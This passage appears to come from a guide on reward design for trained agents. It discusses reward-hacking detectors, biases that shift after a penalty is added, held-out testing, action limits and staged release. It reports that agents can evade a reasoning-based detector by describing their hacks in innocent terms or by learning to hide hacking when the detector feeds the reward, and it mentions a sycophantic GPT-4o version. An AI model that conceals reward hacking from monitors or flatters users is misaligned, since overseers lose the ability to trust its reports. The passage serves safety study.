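The detector also depends on what the agent writes about its own reasoning. Without that text, it caught only 9% of the hacks. A version trained from the start on commands and their output caught 23%. An agent that learned to describe its hacks in innocent terms could therefore go undetected. The test may also overstate how well the detector works, because the hacks came from agents that had been told to hack. A language model then rewrote their messages to remove explicit references to hacking, which may have left traces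 that made the hacks easier to spot.

Byrd's experiments on spoofing used a detector's output as part of the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that this practice can teach a model to hide its reward hacking from the detector. If the detector is kept out of the reward, it can still serve as an independent check.

### When fixing one bias makes another worse

Once designers have found a fault, they usually add a penalty for it and train again. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Reward models often favour long answers, so the team trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted a penalty from its reward for each word fragment it produced. They tested each size of penalty with four random seeds. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual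 questions correctly. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that an answer's length and confidence are both partly related to its quality and to each other. When one stops increasing the reward, training makes more use of the other. They proved that scores on a fixed set of existing answers cannot show whether a correction fixed the problem or moved it elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The new fault appears only in the retrained model's answers. They then reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the problem had moved.

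Their remedy is to retrain on the corrected reward, then measure both the trait they meant to fix and several others, such as confidence and flattery, in the resulting policy. The experiment covers one small chatbot and one kind of penalty, so it does not show how often corrections backfire in trading or games. A rough parallel is how Gran Turismo Sophy got around the hand-written rules on blame.

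### Releasing the trained agent

After training, designers need evidence that played no part in choosing the policy. For a trading agent, this is a final stretch of market data that they use only once. For a recommender, it comes from keeping a random group of users on the old system for months, so that slow changes in what people watch or want have time to appear. Designers have to set aside the data or the users before they start.

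Even a careful test can miss rare failures. If an agent does something harmful on average once in every 1,000 episodes, a test of 3,000 episodes has about a 5% chance of missing it. To be as likely to catch a failure that happens once in a million episodes, testers would need about three million.

Limits on actions reduce the damage from failures that testing missed. A separate program can cap the size of a trading agent's orders or stop a browsing agent from spending money until the user confirms, whatever reward the agent estimates. The same limits should apply during training. Otherwise the agent will learn to rely on actions it can't take in real use, and nobody will have tested what it does when the program blocks them.

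A staged release starts with a small share of users or a small amount of money and grows if the results are good. The designers should decide beforehand which results would stop it, since people can easily explain away a bad sign once a launch date is set. The stopping rule should cover people's judgement as well as numbers, because testers may notice something that the numbers don't measure, as they did with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o.

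Choosing what to measure during a release matters as much as choosing what to reward. Knox and colleagues discuss two figures from California's rules for self-driving cars: the distance driven per collision and the distance driven per *disengagement*. A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes over or the car's autonomous mode switches off. A nervous safety driver who takes over early will make the first figure look better and the second look worse, even though the car hasn't changed. Either figure could mislead on its own, so they suggest reading the two together.
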